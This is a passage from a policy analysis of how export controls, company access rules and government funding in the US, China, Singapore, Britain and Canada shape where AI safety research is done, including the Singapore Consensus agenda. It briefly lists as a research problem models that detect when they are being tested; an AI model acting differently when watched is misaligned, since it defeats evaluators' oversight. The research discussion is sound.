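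Open-weight releases are affected, but the government has not stopped them. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while the draft was still pending. Registration still gives officials a chance to refuse a release. They would have to refuse the whole release, because a company cannot choose who downloads a model once its weights are public.

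If China stopped open releases of its best models, safety researchers abroad could still measure how those models answer questions, but they could no longer study the models' inner workings or try to train away their safeguards. They also could not repeat an experiment on exactly the same version after the developer updated its online service, and they would have to send any questions about weapons and cyberattacks to a company in China.

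Researchers could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, and Western developers also release open models, so the loss would be small at first. It would grow as the available Chinese models fell behind the latest ones. Research on small models would suffer least if the final rules covered only top-ranked systems. Foreign scientists would also find it harder to check the safety claims of Chinese developers, who currently publish few test results.

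### Limits that companies set

Companies also decide who can test their models, often without any order from a government. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not serve users in China. In September 2025 it announced that it would also stop serving companies more than half owned by firms based there or in other countries it does not support. Rules based on ownership exclude different people from rules based on nationality:

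| Researcher | June 2026 order | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a student visa at Stanford | Licence needed | Allowed |
| American at a Chinese company's California subsidiary | No licence needed | Barred |
| British citizen at AISI in London | Licence needed | Allowed |

These limits make it harder for Chinese researchers to check American models than for American researchers to check Chinese ones. A team at Berkeley can download many leading Chinese models and study them in detail, but a team in Beijing has no official access to Claude and would have to run the same tests through unreliable resellers. The Beijing team could still study safety methods on Chinese models, though it would have little reliable evidence of its own about American ones.

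It is often hard to tell whether a company or the government decided to limit access to a model. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 tests. It may have been responding to pressure from Washington, protecting a model with weaker safeguards, or both. A study would overstate the effect of export law if it attributed all lost access to it, and would miss the September request if it counted only formal orders.

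### Losing a model compared with losing chips

Export controls affect laboratories much faster when they cover closed models than when they cover new chips. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, whereas chips a laboratory already owns keep working after a government stops further sales. Model access also returns faster. Fable 5 came back one day after Lutnick withdrew the order, but a laboratory that gets permission to buy chips may wait months for delivery.

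Researchers can partly make up for slower chips with more time or more machines, but neither lets a researcher without access to Mythos 5 test whether it will attack a real software project. Other models are good substitutes only when the question is about a method, such as whether a new way of detecting deception works at all.

A chip shortage may send researchers abroad or towards smaller models, whereas restricting access to models by nationality limits testing to developers' American staff, US agencies and anyone else the government approves. Britain has money, chips and skilled testers, but none of these can replace access that an American company withholds.

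Paper counts would probably not show this kind of loss. A researcher who cannot use the newest model will usually test an older one and still publish, so national totals would hardly change. Developers often name their outside testers in the reports they publish with new models. Counting the foreign testers among them, and checking whether they had access before release, would show more directly whether testing is moving to the United States.

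## Singapore, the United Kingdom and other third countries

Researchers who cannot work in the United States or China could go to Singapore, Britain or Canada, all of which have government-backed AI safety institutes. There is little evidence so far that many have. Public spending explains the growth of AI safety research in these countries at least as well as displacement does. Singapore's best-documented gain is its role as a meeting place for American and Chinese researchers. Since November 2026, US export rules have made it harder for Singapore's universities to buy advanced chips.

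### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the supply of AI chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). Close allies, including Britain and Canada, could buy freely; more than 120 other countries, including Singapore, faced national limits; and China and other embargoed countries remained barred from buying. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

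Each middle-tier country was limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips up to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year did not count towards the limit, so it would hardly have affected a Singaporean university.

In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule therefore can't have moved much safety research, though some companies may have changed their data centre plans during the four months when they expected it to apply.

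### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026, BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced narrower controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Until then, BIS did not count remote computing as an export, so Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

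Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, became the best-known example. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), it used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says only that the company is suspected of selling such access.

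One part of the new rule applies to data centres everywhere. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to customers headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to customers whose parent company is. Significant means a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is

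12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s.

Morrison Foerster notes that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. A data centre that starts serving large Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. Centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

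The other part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Trade statistics give some support to the worry about diversion. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records where the goods were made, so the gap shows that many servers pass through other countries. The figures include ordinary servers that need no licence, but prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit suggest that many of the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia contain AI chips.

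The rule may not last in its present form. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A former State Department official quoted by TechSpot called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule.

### Are universities covered?

The country rule covers universities in Singapore because they are not American companies. If Nanyang Technological University (NTU) orders H100s, the seller needs a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for small orders disappeared along with the AI Diffusion Rule, so the new rule is stricter for a small Singaporean buyer than the one it replaced. NTU could still rent the same chips from an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore.

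It is less clear whether the data centre rule counts Chinese universities as customers. BIS refers to "companies" in its summary, but its explanation of the control uses "entity", which would normally include a university. A cautious data centre operator would probably treat Tsinghua like any other Chinese customer.

| Situation | Is a licence needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| A university in Singapore buys H100s | Yes, unless another exception applies |
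| The same university rents them from a US company's data centre | No |
| A university in London or Toronto buys them | No |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in London to train a language model | Yes, for chips sent there for that use |
| A Chinese university rents 16 H100s abroad | No, if the data centre's Chinese customers stay below the threshold together |

The threshold is high for most safety research. With 758 H100s, a team could have a 400-billion-parameter model read 10 billion tokens of test material in less than eight hours, though a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than a year. A Chinese university could therefore rent enough computing power for nearly any experiment it could afford, but a data centre operator might refuse if it also had large Chinese customers and wanted to stay below the limit.

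The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. BIS's summary lists no similar exemption for safety research. A data centre in Malaysia could rent thousands of chips to a Chinese company for recommending videos without a licence, but would need one to supply the same number for safety experiments.

Suppliers quickly became more cautious than the rule required. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and say that Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there they could not fill existing orders. A university waiting for one of those servers would lose time even if BIS would have granted it a licence. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore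 and Global Data Centers* (2026).

The two parts of the rule affect displacement in opposite ways. The data centre rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a researcher has a reason to move from Tsinghua to NTU, where she escapes the rule whatever passport she holds. The country rule makes NTU less attractive relative to Britain and Canada.

The earlier rental business also moved work abroad, but only the computing. A Beijing team that rented chips in Malaysia stayed in Beijing, and its papers counted as Chinese.

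### Singapore's safety research

Singapore accounts for 165 of the most-cited AI safety papers in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, or 3 per cent of the world total. With a population of about six million, it has about 27 of these papers per million people, compared with roughly five in the United States, Britain and Canada. Nanyang Technological University has authors on 75 of the 165 papers and ranks ninth among organisations worldwide.

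These figures give little information about where the authors came from. Singapore's universities were recruiting scientists from China and elsewhere long before the chip controls, so a professor who left Beijing for NTU in 2010 did not move because of them. Singapore's count would also rise if a group in Shanghai replaced an American co-author with one at NTU, even though nobody had moved. This is plausible because Singapore's ties in AI research had already shifted from the United States towards China between 2000 and 2021.

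Singapore's AI safety institute is also at NTU. In 2024 the government gave the role to the university's Digital Trust Centre, which it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology. The centre opened a few months before the first general chip controls, so those controls cannot explain the decision to fund it.

### Who wrote the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government also brings together researchers who rarely meet elsewhere. It held its second international meeting on AI safety research on 18 and 19 May 2026. The resulting paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out in July and sets out research problems in four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and helping society withstand failures and misuse. The fourth area is new since the 2025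 edition, added because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

Much of the agenda concerns problems that American and Chinese developers share, such as models that can detect when they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann argue that research on managing such risks is often in every country's interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. They also prioritize safeguards for open-weight models, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models.

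The document names 120 people. The table lists each one under the home country of their institution, which required judgment in some cases.

| Home country of institution | Contributors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 | 28% |
| Singapore | 32 | 27% |
| China | 22 | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6% |
| Canada | 4 | 3% |
| Other, international or unclear | 22 | 18% |

Nearly three-quarters of the contributors work for institutions outside Singapore. Of the 32 based there, 11 are officials at the digital ministry or the media and technology regulator that helped run the meeting, and 12 work at universities. China has five of the 14 steering committee members, more than any other country.

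The list includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as Huawei, which is on the US Entity List. American law allows them to discuss open research together anywhere, but meeting in Singapore is easier because Americans do not need a visa and Chinese citizens have been able to visit for 30 days without one since 2024.

Agreeing on a list of priorities falls well short of doing joint research. The contributors signed as individuals, and the document commits no money or chips to its priorities. A few contributors may later write papers together, which would show up in the co-authorship data.

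Singapore's neutrality could also become harder to maintain. BIS warned that it might impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Singapore may have to police Chinese companies' use of computing power for the United States while inviting Chinese researchers to its meetings.

### What Britain and Canada offer

Britain spends by far the most of the three countries on its institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Canada's institute, founded in November 2024, has about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget.

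| Programme | Resources | Who can benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million, from 2022 | Mainly researchers employed in Singapore |
| AISI | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Job applicants of any nationality, subject to security checks |
| AISI's Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026, partly from companies and charities | Researchers in Britain and abroad |
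| Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia chips | Mainly researchers at British organisations |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Grants mainly for researchers at Canadian institutions |

Eligibility for most of this money depends on where a researcher works, not on citizenship. A Chinese citizen with a post at the University of Toronto can apply for Canadian funding, but an American at Stanford usually has to find a Canadian partner. AISI's Alignment Project, however, also pays for work abroad, and its first 60 or so grants went to projects in eight countries. A British grant to a group in California increases British spending on safety research without bringing any of that research to Britain.

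Isambard-AI has about seven times the computing power that triggers the November rule for Chinese customers. A university group using a small part of it for weeks could complete experiments that few academic groups in Singapore or China could run on their own machines.

Researchers whom the United States turns away may also face restrictions in Britain and Canada. In Britain, Chinese citizens need a security certificate for postgraduate study or research in sensitive fields, including AI. The government refused certificates to about 1,100 applicants in 2022, up from 13 in 2016. Since 2024, Canada's federal research councils have rejected grant applications in sensitive fields, including AI, if any researcher on the project has current ties to one of roughly 100 listed foreign institutions. Most are Chinese, including Beihang University.

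The Canadian rule covers only current ties, while the American entry ban also covers past ones. A Beihang graduate who has cut her ties to the university could therefore do federally funded safety research in Montreal even if she could not get a student visa to study at Berkeley. A visiting professor on leave from Beihang could not do that research in Montreal, because he would still be affiliated with the university.

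A safety researcher who moved to London partly to test unreleased American models would still depend on decisions in Washington, as the White House's request to developers in September 2026 showed.

### Displacement, public money or neutral ground?

Safety research output in other English-speaking countries did not grow unusually fast, which it should have done if restrictions were sending many researchers there. In ETO's data, safety papers from Britain, Canada and Australia grew by an average of 144 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 139 per cent for Germany, France, Italy and Japan. A large effect should be visible, because displaced students mostly chose English-speaking countries after 2016 and many would have been publishing by 2024.

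Publication counts could easily hide a small inflow of researchers. Twenty extra researchers who each contributed to two papers a year would add 40 papers to Britain's annual output of perhaps 600, and the growth rates of similar countries already differ by far more than that. ETO's definition of safety research is also so broad that the figures would barely change if a few dozen specialists in the most advanced models moved.

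Public spending better explains the institutes, which exist because governments decided to pay for them. It explains the increase in papers less well, because AISI opened in November 2023 and Canada's institute a year later, too late to have much effect on papers published by the end of 2024. General growth in AI research probably accounts for most of that increase.

The evidence that Singapore serves as neutral ground is strong, but it only covers meetings. Neutrality explains why 88 people from institutions based elsewhere put their names to a document written there, but a two-day meeting needs few researchers permanently based in Singapore.

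More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. In a hypothetical example, Singapore pays for 20 new safety posts, and people from the United States and China fill 12 of them. Six of the 12 would have stayed where they were without the restrictions, but without the new posts, those six might have gone to Canada or left the field. They still count as displaced even though Singapore paid for their posts, but counting all 12 would double the estimate of displacement.

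Employment records could distinguish between these explanations better than paper counts. For each safety researcher hired since 2019, a university or institute could report their previous post, who pays their salary, and any offer or visa they had lost elsewhere. If restrictions were displacing researchers, more would arrive from the United States and China after particular restrictions took effect, especially people who had lost access to chips, grants or visas. If public money were the main cause, hiring would increase after new budgets and draw people from many countries. If Singapore were mainly a meeting place, visits and joint papers would increase but permanent posts would not.

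Singapore would be the easiest place to start. NTU had only 75 top-cited papers over six years, about 12 a year, so one productive group moving there could noticeably raise the total, and a researcher could trace most of the authors' careers by hand. The November rule also gives a clear date for a before-and-after comparison. If chips strongly affect where safety researchers work, NTU should have more trouble than British and Canadian universities recruiting people for large experiments, while its recruitment for work on small models should hardly change.
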